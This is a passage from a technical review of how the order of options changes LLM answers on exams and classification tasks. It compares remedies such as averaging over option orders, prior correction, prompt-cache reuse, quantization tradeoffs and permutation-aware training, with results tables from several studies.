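FlanT5 gained almost nothing from averaging because its answers barely depended on the order. Llama2-chat-7B gained seven points on RACE++ and nearly ten on CosmosQA, a set of common-sense questions about short passages (62.1% to 72.0%). Even with averaging, it missed almost a third of the RACE++ questions, and its accuracy was 18 points below FlanT5-3B's with a single prompt.

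FlanT5 was stable only on the kind of task it had been trained on. When Liusie and colleagues asked the 11B version which of two summaries was better, its sensitivity was between 0.38 and 0.44, depending on the quality being judged. Averaging over the two orders raised accuracy by 4 to 9 points. So a model that is stable on exam questions may be unstable on a classification task.

The middle columns compare averaging with a correction for letter preference. With a single weight per letter, shared by all questions, Llama2-chat-7B gained only 0.7 points. With weights fitted separately to each question, it gained 5.5 points, compared with 7.1 from full averaging. Fitting weights to each question is only a diagnostic, because it requires all 24 orders anyway. These results suggest that averaging mostly corrected this model's preference for certain letters, and that the preferred letters varied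 by question.

In the summary comparisons, by contrast, the model favored the same letter on most items, so one weight per letter, shared across items, recovered most of the gain from averaging over orders. On judgments of factual consistency, FlanT5-11B scored 70.5% with a single order, 77.8% with the shared weights and 79.7% with the average.

Even with weights fitted to each question, Llama2-chat-7B's sensitivity on RACE++ was 0.35, about half its original value. Something other than a letter preference causes the remaining sensitivity. Averaging over option orders removes it too, but this added only 1.6 points of accuracy.

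Liusie and colleagues then tried to keep the benefit of averaging without the 24 prompts. They trained small models of 110 or 330 million parameters to reproduce a large model's averaged answers, without an answer key. On RACE++, the small models mostly failed to learn the task directly. Three of the four scored about 27%, where guessing would give 25%, and the fourth reached 47.9%.

The small models did much better when their input also included one answer sampled from Llama2-chat-7B under a single option order. The best small model raised accuracy from 58.4% for those sampled answers to 68.1%, close to the 68.3% from full averaging. Its sensitivity was still 0.25, so reordering the options would sometimes change its answer. It was trained on the averaged answers, including the wrong ones, and needed about 30,000 training questions to reach this accuracy.

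### Forty-one models on 12 benchmarks

In October 2026, Ok and colleagues ran the largest comparison of remedies, testing 41 open models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks with two, four or ten options. They asked each question under all K rotations of its K options and read the probabilities of the option letters.

Weaker models flipped more. Across all model-benchmark pairs, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95. Part of this is arithmetic, because high accuracy leaves little room for flips. But with four options, accuracy doesn't limit the flip rate when it is 75% or less, and among those pairs the correlation was still −0.88. The correlation between a model's flip rate on one benchmark and its accuracy on others was −0.89.

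Ok and colleagues also tested Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture that models flip when they are unsure. They measured the gap between each question's two most probable options under the original order. For a typical model and benchmark, the question that flipped had the smaller gap in 85% of pairs of one flipped and one unflipped question. The figure was still 76% among questions that the model got wrong under every rotation, so the gap does not merely reflect accuracy. They did not manipulate the gap, so the evidence is correlational.

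They compared three remedies on the benchmarks with at least three options: PriDe, reversal averaging, and a simpler prior correction that divides by each letter's mean probability over 5% of the questions.

The first two result columns below give geometric means of the relative changes. The range is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across runs that each keep the right answer at one letter. "Swapped ranks" is the share of model pairs whose order on a benchmark changes from one rotation to another.

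| Remedy | Flip rate | Skew of flipping answers | Range across letters | Swapped ranks | Accuracy | Same wrong answer in every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Mean letter probability | −3% | −39% | 8.2 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal averaging | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
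| PriDe, then reversal | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Mean letter probability, then reversal | −43% | −46% | 4.6 | 10.5% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

Prior correction and reversal averaging do about equally well on the range across letters. But reversal averaging cut flips by about two fifths and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, while prior correction left flips almost unchanged and raised accuracy by half a point. The range alone is therefore not enough to choose between them.

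Reversal averaging also kept model rankings more stable than prior correction did, with 10.6% of model pairs swapping places between rotations instead of 15.4%. Prior correction likely helps less because the right answers in any one rotation are spread over all the letters, so a preference for A helps on some questions and hurts on others. Scores differ between rotations mostly because of which questions happen to flip, and prior correction doesn't reduce flips.

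With a fixed list of classes, by contrast, all the neutral reviews have their right answer at the same letter, so the range across letters becomes a difference in recall between classes. A prior correction that narrows that range could therefore help classification more than it helped on exams, where the gain was half a point.

Combining the two remedies reduced the range to about 5 points, lower than either achieved alone, but added almost nothing to reversal averaging on accuracy, flips or rankings. Applying two prior corrections in sequence also added little. A prior correction such as PriDe complements reversal averaging because it can remove a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones, which reversal averaging can't do, as the algebra of mirrored letters predicts.

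The remedy table has no row for averaging over all orders, because that makes the flip rate zero by construction. The table therefore doesn't show whether averaging over all orders would improve accuracy more than reversal does.

### Answers that become stable and wrong

The last column of the table shows the main drawback of reversal averaging. Of every 100 questions, about 16 stopped flipping, with roughly ten settling on the right answer and six on a wrong one. Fewer than one started flipping.

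Accuracy rose by much less than ten points because the model had already been getting those ten questions right under some orders. Of the six that settled on a wrong answer, about two in five had been wrong under every rotation, with the model only switching between wrong options, so they didn't lower the score. The others did, because the model had sometimes answered them correctly.

In nine out of ten cases where averaging gave a wrong answer, that answer was the option the model had chosen most often across the rotations and their reversals. Averaging is meant to find the model's usual answer, and in those cases it did.

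Averaging can make agreement between orders a slightly weaker sign that an answer is right. Suppose a user accepts a model's answer only when a list and its reversal produce the same one. In Zhang's November 2026 tests of vision-language models, this check accepted 84.1% of ordinary answers, and 81.5% of those were right. After averaging over rotations, it accepted 93.0%, and 79.3% of those were right. Accuracy among accepted answers fell because averaging had also made some wrong answers consistent across the two orders.

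### How far the rotations stand in for all orders

When Ok and colleagues ran eight of the models under all 24 orders, they found that the four rotations understated the flip rate by about ten points. But the rotations ranked the combinations of model and benchmark almost exactly as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.997, so they are enough for a researcher who only wants to know which model is less stable.

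Eleven other sets of four orders also put each option once at each position and contain no order together with its reversal. The flip rate on those sets was between 37.5% and 38.7%, so it doesn't depend on using rotations. But the questions that flipped varied by set. About one in ten questions that got the same answer under all the rotations got different answers on another set.

Reversal averaging, which combines only two orders, also made answers more likely to hold under untried orders. On the models for which Ok and colleagues had kept unrounded probabilities, 14.6% of the questions that were stable over the rotations flipped on another set of orders. The figure was 4.6% after reversal averaging and 15.8% after PriDe, which corrects for the model's prior instead.

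These models are all open and always give the same answer to the same prompt. Ok and colleagues also asked three closed OpenAI models 535 exam questions under the four rotations, and repeated the first order to measure noise. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.6% of its answers between two orders and 1.7% between two identical prompts. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed clearly more answers when the order changed (21.0%) than when it stayed the same (16.8%).

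If that pattern holds for classification, averaging over orders would mostly remove random variation from such models' answers, and repeating the same prompt several times might remove nearly as much. Nobody seems to have made that comparison on class labels. It would require adding a third arm to the trial that repeats one order as many times as there are orders in the average.

### Averaging on lists of classes

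Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to ordinary LLM text classification. They gave their eleven models 300 texts from each of the two 20-label tasks described earlier and averaged log-probabilities over all 20 rotations of the label list.

Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.7% on the bank messages and from 60.9% to 66.8% on the posts. All eleven models improved on both tasks. Some order sensitivity remained.

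Averaging over orders improved accuracy little or not at all on shorter lists. One two-class task was to decide whether a text tries to slip unauthorised instructions to a model. Averaging the two orders removed all the flips on this task, but accuracy rose only from 72.0% to 73.3%. Accuracy improved for three models, fell for four and stayed the same for one. On a public set of 213 small decisions of various kinds, averaging did not measurably change the accuracy of any of eight models.

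The improvements on 20 classes are large, but they combine two effects. The single list may be in an unlucky order for a model, so that any change of order would help on average. Averaging may also produce better answers than a typical single order does. The agreement among eleven models doesn't separate these effects, because the models were presumably all given the same list, and those that favor early positions would all suffer if the wrong classes came first.

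Zhang's image study does separate them, using two datasets with fixed classes. EuroSAT contains the satellite images described earlier, and Pets contains photographs of 26 breeds. The study tested seven vision-language models on 1,000 images from each dataset, again averaging log-probabilities over all rotations.

| Model | EuroSAT accuracy: single list | Rotation average | Answers changed by reversal: before | After | Pets accuracy: single list | Rotation average | Answers changed by reversal: before | After |
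|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 52.1% | 53.5% | 36.0% | 29.1% | 75.7% | 80.8% | 25.9% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.3% | 54.5% | 31.2% | 6.8% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.0% | 54.6% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 87.6% | 90.5% | 12.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% | 36.6% | 22.1% | 12.1% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48.7% | 46.6% | 57.1% | 7.6% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 13.8% | 8.5% |
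| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 49.3% | 50.5% | 59.8% | 30.9% | 44.4% | 49.0% | 55.4% | 41.4% |
| Idefics3-8B | 35.6% | 39.7% | 29.2% | 13.6% | 61.1% | 68.6% | 41.1% | 8.8% |

Averaging made every model more stable on both datasets. Accuracy rose for all seven models on Pets but fell for three on EuroSAT. The gain in stability doesn't predict the gain in accuracy. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, went from changing 57% of its EuroSAT answers to changing under 8%, but lost two points of accuracy. Zhang also tested question sets in which the options vary. Across all 40 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose in 34, by 1.4 points on average.

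Averaging over orders lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on EuroSAT. The model had given too much probability to "annual crop", the first class in the list, and to "forest", another early class. When averaging removed the advantage of the early places, accuracy fell from 55% to 36% on images of annual crops and from 82% to 74% on forests. Accuracy on pastures, the sixth class, rose from 30% to 51%. But there were 107 annual-crop images and only 67 pasture images, so the losses outweighed the gains.

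Some of the model's correct answers on annual crops therefore came from the label's position and not from the image. Removing them lowers the score and makes it less misleading. Zhang tested this by asking the model about each image once, with the classes in a new random order each time. The accuracy of those answers estimates the mean accuracy over orders.

| Dataset and model | Fixed list, asked once | Random list for each image, asked once | Rotation average from the fixed list | Rotation average from the random lists |
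|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, Qwen3-VL-2B | 52.1% | 54.2% | 53.5% | 54.9% |
| EuroSAT, Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.3% | 55.1% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| EuroSAT, Idefics3-8B | 35.6% | 33.0% | 39.7% | 37.4% |
| Pets, Qwen3-VL-2B | 75.7% | 77.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Pets, Qwen3-VL-4B | 89.0% | 88.8% | 89.3% | 89.1% |

On EuroSAT, the fixed list had overstated Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 2.2 points. Only the remaining 0.6 points of its loss came from averaging itself, which is within the margin of error. On Pets, the fixed list of breeds had understated Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy by 1.8 points, and averaging gained another 3.5. About one third of the apparent five-point gain therefore came from a bad starting order, and two thirds was a real improvement over a typical order.

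With 1,000 images, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. The design is still worth copying because it needs only one extra prompt per text and shows how much of a before-and-after difference is due to the starting list.

### Preferences that rotation cannot reach

Moving a class through every position cancels a preference for positions, but not a preference for the class name itself. Qwen3-VL-4B classified none of the 103 "permanent crop" images correctly with the fixed list, and 4% after averaging over all ten positions. Position was therefore a small part of why it didn't choose that class.

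Zhang then divided the averaged probabilities by the model's general preference for each class, estimated from its answers to other images. When Zhang estimated the preference on half of the images and tested on the other half, the four Qwen models gained 1.2 to 4.0 points on EuroSAT and 0.2 to 1.8 on Pets. This prior correction complements averaging here because the two remove different preferences.

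The correction worked because the classes were about equally common, so a class that the model chose very often was probably one it chose too often. In the same study, the correction lowered accuracy on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about pictures, each with its own options. Zhang estimated the model's preference for each answer word across all the questions, and that estimate correlated at 0.83 to 0.86 with how often the word was right. Dividing it out left each of the four Qwen models with between 2 and 15 fewer correct answers out of 1,145. Real collections of texts, in which one class can make up most of the items, are more like A-OKVQA than like the balanced image sets.

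### Why a vote can score below the average order

*Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* found that combining orders by majority vote lowered accuracy. An 11-billion-parameter Llama vision model labelled each pair of a picture and a sentence under all six orders of "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". Its mean accuracy over the six orders was 41.0%, but a majority vote scored 33.7%.

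The vote counted an item as right only if at least four of its six answers were right, so an item with three right answers counted as wrong even if no other label had as many votes. This rule accounts for some of the drop, and the study's counts limit how much. A label with three votes wins outright only if the other three votes are split between both other labels, and all three labels came up for only 964 of about 14,700 items. Counting all of those items as right would add 6.6 points and bring the vote to about 40%, still just under the mean over orders. The vote could clearly exceed that mean only if the rule for breaking three-to-three ties happened to favor the right label.

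The study takes the drop as a sign that the model often changes its prediction, and about 7,600 items did get more than one label. But as the earlier voting example showed, varying answers can raise or lower the score of a vote, depending on whether each item's most frequent label is correct.

This model leaned heavily towards "entailment", which was the right answer for about 35% of the items. It chose that label for 57% of items when it was listed first and 83% when it was listed last. Suppose a simplified model answers "entailment" for every item under four of the six orders and gives another label under the remaining two, and that those two answers are right for items in the other classes.

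| True class | Share of items | Right answers out of six | Contribution to mean accuracy | Contribution to majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 35% | 4 | 23.3 points | 35 points |
| Contradiction or neutral | 65% | 2 | 21.7 points | 0 points |
| All | 100% | | 45% | 35% |

Voting over the orders lowers the score by ten points. The vote returns "entailment", the class the model favours, on every item, and discards the answers from the two orders in which the model chose another class. A single order picked at random would have kept a third of the correct answers on the other classes.

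With the same behavior on a collection in which 60% of the items are entailments, the mean accuracy would be 53.3% and the vote would score 60%, although the model is no better at telling the classes apart. The vote and the mean accuracy are equal when entailments make up 50% of the items. A vote that raises accuracy on a collection dominated by the class the model predicts most often may therefore lower it on a balanced one. This problem would show up in macro-F1, because the vote's F1 is zero on two of the classes in both collections.

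Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes would help only if the model were more confident in its minority answers than in its usual one. The visual-entailment study doesn't show whether this is true, because it used written answers and had no probabilities. Another option for ordered classes, used by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, is to round the mean of the class numbers.

Averaging worked better in the other trials because their models were usually right more often than wrong on the items whose answers changed with the option order. In the tests by Ok and colleagues, about three in five of the questions that reversal averaging settled ended on the right answer. In the visual-entailment test, by contrast, the model's mean accuracy was only two points above the 38.8% it would have scored by always answering "contradiction". A researcher can check which case applies by running all the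 orders on a few hundred labelled texts and comparing each class's mean recall over orders with its recall under the averaged prediction. If averaging raises recall on the class the model favors and lowers it on the others, it is strengthening the model's bias.

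## What averaging costs, and cheaper substitutes

Classifying 1,000 texts with one fixed list of labels takes 1,000 calls to the model, and every extra order adds another 1,000.

| Labels | A list and its reverse | Cyclic orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 3,628,800,000 |
| 77 | 2,000 | 77,000 | about 10^116 |

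With three labels, using all the orders takes only twice as many calls as using the rotations, so it is probably practical for sorting reviews by sentiment. With five labels it takes 24 times as many, and with ten labels each text would need 3,628,800 calls. Prior correction, which estimates the model's preference for certain letters from a 5% sample, would need 1,200 calls for five labels.

Rotations also require many more tokens on long lists, because each call repeats the whole list. Doubling the number of labels doubles both the number of calls and the length of the list in each, so the model reads four times as many label tokens.

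Some models have little order sensitivity. *Maya a1* ran a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on three small classification tasks under every rotation of the options. Its answers changed on 0.9% of 106 sentiment texts, 2.4% of 82 hardware reports and none of 58 support tickets. The rates would probably be higher on ordinary texts, because the study had discarded every text on which two runs of another LLM disagreed. Running the rotations on a few hundred texts first would show whether a model is order-sensitive enough to justify averaging.

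### Sampling orders at random

When the full set is too large, a user can draw M orders at random and average over those. If a label's probability has a standard deviation of s across all orders, the sampled average typically differs from the full average by about s/√M. With s = 0.2, the error is about 0.10 with four orders and about 0.05 with 16, so halving the error takes four times as many calls.

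The predicted label depends on the gap between the top two labels. Suppose the leading label is ahead by 0.15 on average over all orders, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.30 across orders. If the gap is roughly normally distributed, the runner-up will score higher 31% of the time with a single random order, 16% of the time when averaging four orders, and 2% of the time when averaging 16.

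Independent random draws also leave the positions unbalanced. With five labels and five random orders, any given label has a 33% chance of never being listed first. A better way to use five calls is to shuffle the list once and use its five rotations, so that each label appears once in each position. Reshuffling for each text keeps the remaining errors from favoring the same class across the collection.

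A user can also vary the number of calls according to the answers. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) estimates a model's chance of answering a question correctly by asking it repeatedly with varying sets of four options. It stops when the standard deviation of the estimate falls below 0.05. By the usual formula for a proportion, that takes about 36 answers if the model is right 90% of the time and 100 if it is right half the time. A classifier could use a similar stopping rule for the gap between its top two labels, making fewer calls for clear texts than for close ones.

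The simplest version is to ask under two orders and continue only if the answers differ. *Maya a1* gives an idea of how much this misses. It tested Laya, a small classifier that reads a list of options and scores each one without generating text. On five-option questions, one-third of the answers changed across the full set of five orders. Two random orders revealed 56% of these unstable questions, and four revealed 92%. At these rates, starting with two orders would take about 2,550 calls for 1,000 texts instead of 5,000, and would miss about 145 unstable texts. Many of those would still get their usual label, since two orders agreed on it.

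Low confidence could also trigger averaging. Laya's answers changed with the option order on 54% of the third of questions where it was least confident, compared with 16% of the middle third and 8% of the most confident third. The study averaged confidence over the orders, so confidence from a single call would probably be a somewhat worse guide.

Two samples of orders can give different answers, even when both are large. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which averages over sampled orders on long option lists, checks for this by repeating the procedure with five random seeds on one model and dataset. It also tries splitting a long list into groups, picking a winner from each and then comparing the winners. This makes each comparison easier, but a correct option that loses in its group can no longer be chosen, and such errors increase with the number of options.

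### What hidden reasoning adds

The call counts are based on each call producing one letter. A reasoning model generates many more tokens before it answers, and commercial services typically charge for them even when the user can't see them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues counted an average of 268 hidden tokens before DeepSeek V4 Pro's one-character reply. At that rate, running 1,000 texts through five rotations would generate about 1.3 million tokens instead of 5,000.

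Generated tokens usually cost several times as much as prompt tokens. If they cost five times as much, a 150-token prompt with a one-letter reply costs the same as 155 prompt tokens, and adding 268 hidden reasoning tokens raises that to 1,495. Five rotations with reasoning would then cost about 48 times as much as one call without it.

Reasoning also makes the answers harder to average. *TextReasoningBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning methods for text classification, describes the model as generating a chain of reasoning and a label together. The label's probability therefore depends on which chain the model generated. With only one sample per order, a vote over five orders mixes the effect of order with sampling randomness.

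### The gain from each extra order

*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, Logesh L and Misri, 2026), a November study from Intel, measured the benefit of each additional option order. It tested two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, each on 1,200 four-option questions, 300 from each of four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks consist of school science questions, one is MMLU, and the fourth asks for the most plausible continuation of a text.

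Khan and colleagues gave the models each question under eight option orders: the four rotations of the original list and the four rotations of its reverse. They averaged the probabilities of the letters A to D within each group of four orders, then compared the two groups' answers to measure the remaining order sensitivity.

| | 0.6B, one order | 0.6B, four orders | 1.7B, one order | 1.7B, four orders |
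|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.4% | 54.8% | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Flip rate between the two groups | 0.416 | 0.193 | 0.277 | 0.153 |
| Mean confidence | 67.6% | 57.9% | 91.4% | 79.7% |
| Calibration error | 0.182 | 0.032 | 0.240 | 0.084 |

After averaging, reversing the starting list still changed 19.3% of the smaller model's answers and 15.3% of the larger one's. On their 20-label tasks, Zhang and colleagues found about as much sensitivity after averaging over rotations.

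The first extra order brought more than half of the gain in accuracy, adding 3.5 points for the 0.6B model and 3.2 for the 1.7B model. The third and fourth orders together added about 1.8 and 0.6. Khan and colleagues give the fullest breakdown for versions of the models with their weights, the numbers that make up a model, rounded to 6 bits:

| Orders averaged | 0.6B accuracy | 0.6B flip rate | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B flip rate |
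|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 0.400 | 68.3% | 0.256 |
| 2 | 53.6% | 0.308 | 70.6% | 0.195 |
| 3 | 54.9% | 0.246 | 71.4% | 0.172 |
| 4 | 55.9% | 0.196 | 72.0% | 0.140 |

Stability keeps improving after accuracy has nearly leveled off. Two orders could be enough for someone who only wants a higher score, but there is more reason to run four when the labels need to be repeatable.

Using a larger model may be more efficient than averaging over more label orders. Four passes through the 0.6B model use about 2.4 billion weights in total and score 54.8%, while one pass through the 1.7B model uses 1.7 billion and scores 67.4%.

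### Choosing between the combining rules

Averaging probabilities, averaging log-probabilities and voting gave almost the same accuracy. Khan and colleagues compared the three rules in detail on models quantized to 4 bits, and the differences were at most half a point, well within the margin of error.

The flip rates differed more between the three methods. For the 0.6B model at 4 bits, 27.1% of answers still changed after averaging log-probabilities, 31.0% after averaging probabilities and 32.7% after a vote. Averaging log-probabilities gave the lowest rate in all eight settings where the model still performed above chance, as expected from the algebra of rotations.

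In one of their examples, averaging probabilities finds the right answer where voting produces a tie. The question asks what would be most useful at home during a power failure, and the right answer is flashlights and extra batteries. The 0.6B model at 4 bits chose label A under all four rotations, so each option received one vote. But the right option's mean probability was 0.38, against 0.24 for the runner-up.

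### Confidence after averaging

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Khan and colleagues measured calibration error by sorting the answers into ten confidence bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers.

Both models were badly overconfident with a single order. The 1.7B model was 91% confident on average but right only 67% of the time. Averaging over orders lowered its confidence to 80% and raised its accuracy to 71%. When the model favors different options under different orders, averaging spreads the probability across them, so the result reflects uncertainty that may not show up with a single order.

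Averaging improves calibration more than it helps confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. For the 0.6B model, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time with one order and 72% after averaging. For the 1.7B model, these figures were 78% and 80%. So most of the improvement in calibration comes from lowering confidence overall. A user with some labeled texts could get much of that improvement from a single order by using the texts to learn how far to scale the confidence down.

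Averaging can also lower confidence too far. At 4 bits, the 0.6B model's averaged answers were 39% confident but 48% correct. Cai and colleagues derived this effect for two options, where averaging probabilities pulls a preference towards one half. Whether this pull helps depends on how overconfident the model was before averaging, so anyone setting a confidence threshold should base it on the averaged probabilities.

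A user who sees only the model's written answers, not its probabilities, can count how many option orders agree with the combined answer. This count separated right from wrong answers about as well as the averaged probability did, with figures of 70% and 80% for the two models.

### More orders or more precise weights

People who run a model on their own computer can save memory by rounding its weights to fewer bits. Khan and colleagues asked whether a fixed amount of compute is better used for more precise weights or for more option orders. They measured compute by the bytes of weights the model reads, counting one pass at the usual 16 bits as 1. On this scale, a pass at 8 bits is 0.52, at 6 bits 0.39, at 4 bits 0.27 and at 3 bits 0.20.

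| Several orders, fewer bits | One order, more bits | Cost | Difference in accuracy, 0.6B | Difference in accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders at 6 bits | 16 bits | 0.78 and 1.00 | +4.1 points | +3.2 points |
| 2 orders at 8 bits | 16 bits | 1.03 and 1.00 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| 4 orders at 4 bits | 16 bits | 1.06 and 1.00 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 orders at 4 bits | 8 bits | 0.53 and 0.52 | −8.3 | −2.1 |
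| 2 orders at 3 bits | 6 bits | 0.41 and 0.39 | −25.5 | −41.3 |

The differences in the third row are within the margin of error. Across ten such comparisons for each model, using more orders did better in two, using more bits did better in seven, and one was a tie. Khan and colleagues advise using 6-bit weights and using the rest of the budget for up to four orders. With a budget below about 0.4, they advise one pass at 4 bits.

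Rounding to 6 bits did not reduce accuracy, so the savings could be used to run a second order. Below 6 bits, rounding reduced accuracy by more than averaging could recover. At 4 bits, the 0.6B model answered A 78% of the time. Averaging over four orders raised its accuracy by 12.6 points, more than twice the gain at 16 bits, but only to 47.8%, which is below the unrounded model's accuracy with one order. At 3 bits, both models were close to guessing, and averaging barely helped.

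Part of the advantage in the first row comes from the rounding. Even with one order, the 6-bit models scored 1.8 and 0.9 points higher than the 16-bit models, and Khan and colleagues can't explain why. The second order added about two points.

The table's measure overstates the resources that extra orders need when a computer processes several together, because the computer then reads the weights only once. The measure also leaves out one large block of weights that the study kept at 16 bits. Counting that block raises the figure for a 6-bit pass from 0.39 to 0.50 or more.

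The advice may not transfer to other models or to classification. The two models are very small, and the rounding method is the simplest available. The exam-style questions each had their own options, and the right answer appeared at each letter equally often. A classifier with a fixed list of labels and uneven classes could gain more or less from averaging. Users should also test the rounded model they will run, because the questions on which the 0.6B model was unstable at 16 bits were mostly not the ones on which it was unstable at 4 bits (correlation 0.20).

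### What the substitutes require

Four other approaches reduce the number of calls, shorten them or remove the list. The table gives the cost of classifying 1,000 texts with five labels.

| Approach | Calls | What the user needs | Can the order of the list change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over rotations | 5,000 | Written answers are enough for a vote | Yes, but less often |
| Rotations that reuse the shared part of the prompt | 5,000, but shorter | Control over how the model runs | Yes, but less often |
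| Train the model on reordered lists | 1,000 | The model's weights, training data, usually labeled | Yes, but less often |
| Train a small network to choose the order | 1,000 | An open model, labeled data | Almost never |
| Ask about each label separately | 5,000, but shorter | Probabilities of "yes" and "no", some labeled data | No |

### Reusing the shared part of the prompt

A language model that reads from left to right stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. A token's results don't depend on the tokens after it. If the prompt puts the options last, the stored results for the instructions and text before them are therefore the same under every option order.

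Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, use this to make averaging cheaper:

1. The model reads the instructions and the text once, and the program keeps the stored results.
2. The program attaches a copy of those results to each reordered list of options.
3. The model processes all the lists together as a batch, and the program averages the probabilities.

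If the shared part has S tokens, the option list has L tokens and there are k orders, the cost falls from k(S + L) tokens to S + kL. The share saved is

(k − 1)·S / (k·(S + L))

With a 100-token shared part, a 20-token list and five rotations, the model processes 200 tokens instead of 600, a 67% reduction. With 77 labels, a 400-token list and a 50-token text, the reduction is only 11%, because the list makes up most of the prompt.

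For long lists and short texts, putting the list first would take less computation. The program could store the results of processing each of the 77 rotated lists and reuse them for every text, so each text would take 77 × 50 = 3,850 new tokens instead of about 30,850. Moving the list changes the prompt, though, so the user would have to check that accuracy doesn't drop.

Guda and colleagues tested three models with about 3 billion parameters each on four question sets. Reuse saved 36–55% of the tokens and 84–95% of the running time. They also mention token savings of over 90%, but that figure seems to describe running time. Running time fell by more than the token savings can explain, presumably because the program ran the orders as a batch.

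Reuse should give the same probabilities as separate calls, apart from small rounding differences, so it doesn't change how averaging affects accuracy. The accuracy gains that Guda and colleagues report are hard to interpret, because one table lists Phi-2's accuracy before averaging on an eight-option question set as 63.0% and another lists it as 15.8%.

They also average over at most 24 orders and describe the result as free of order bias. That is true for four options, which have exactly 24 orders. Eight options have 40,320 orders, so a different sample of 24 could give a different answer.

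The saving is small for reasoning models. In the price example above, storing 100 of the 150 prompt tokens would cut the cost of five plain calls by about half, but by only about 5% if each call used 268 hidden tokens.

### Training the model to answer alike

Training moves the cost from every use of the model to a single stage beforehand. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, adapt a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. In ordinary GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Their version, PA-GRPO, works on groups of reordered prompts:

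1. For each four-option question, the program makes five prompts: the four rotations and the reversed list.
2. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, 40 in all, and the program matches each letter to the option it stood for.
3. An answer earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, with small adjustments for length and format.
4. It earns another +1 if it matches the most common choice among the 40, and −1 if it does not. If two choices tie, every answer gets −1.
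5. The program compares each answer's total with the average of all 40, not with the average for its own prompt.

The last step matters when the model is always right under one order and always wrong under another. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal in this case, because all eight answers to each prompt get the same score. PA-GRPO makes the wrong answers less likely, because they score below the average for the whole group.

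If most of the 40 answers are wrong in the same way, the reward for agreement cancels the reward for correctness. A right answer earns +1 − 1 = 0 and the common wrong answer earns −1 + 1 = 0, so training no longer favors the right one. Doubling the weight on agreement, which Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also tried, would make training favor the wrong one.

They trained on labeled exam questions and comparisons of chatbot responses, keeping only items on which Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer when the option order changed. They tested the models under all 24 orders. In the table, consistency is the average share of the 24 orders that gave each item's most common answer, so a model that never changes its answer scores 100%.

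| Llama-3.1-8B | School science: accuracy | Consistency | GPQA: accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 73.0% | 82.5% | 27.3% | 40.0% |
| Untrained, step by step | 84.6% | 84.2% | 24.5% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 89.0% | 92.1% | 29.5% | 55.6% |
| PA-GRPO, direct answer | 86.5% | 89.9% | 31.0% | 54.1% |
| PA-GRPO, step by step | 89.3% | 92.9% | 32.1% | 57.2% |

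Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from reasoning step by step and from ordinary GRPO. On the science questions, PA-GRPO added only 0.3 points of accuracy and 0.8 points of consistency to ordinary GRPO. The gains were larger in some other tests. For example, Qwen3-8B's consistency on GPQA rose from 63.2% to 72.4%. Training on all 24 orders instead of five raised the accuracy of the majority answer on a short version of MMLU from 75% to 77%, but took almost five times as much compute.

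The learned stability may also depend on the prompt format. On one set of response comparisons, the trained Llama made the same choice under both orders 87.2% of the time when the options moved and the letters stayed in place, as in training. It made the same choice 62.8% of the time when only the letters changed, and 66.9% when the options moved with their letters. A classifier trained on lettered lists might therefore be less stable with different symbols.

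Guda and colleagues tried training without labels, by penalizing changes in the probabilities from one order to another. A model can avoid that penalty by giving every option the same probability, so they added a second penalty for being too uncertain. After training, one Llama model's probabilities on medical exam questions hardly varied with the order, but reversing the options still changed 21% of its answers, and its accuracy fell from 37.0% to 32.1%. A Qwen model trained on four-option questions fell from 89.5% to 30.1% accuracy on the eight-option set.

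*Maya a1* reports the closest test with class labels. It trained Laya on 2,818 texts written and labeled by an LLM, shuffling the options each time. The share of test questions whose answer changed under any tested order fell from 25.8% to 7.2%, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 86.3%. Training on the same texts without shuffling cut the share to 11.4%, so most of the drop came from learning the tasks. A vote over the orders raised the original model's accuracy by 0.6 points and took 4.1 times the computation.

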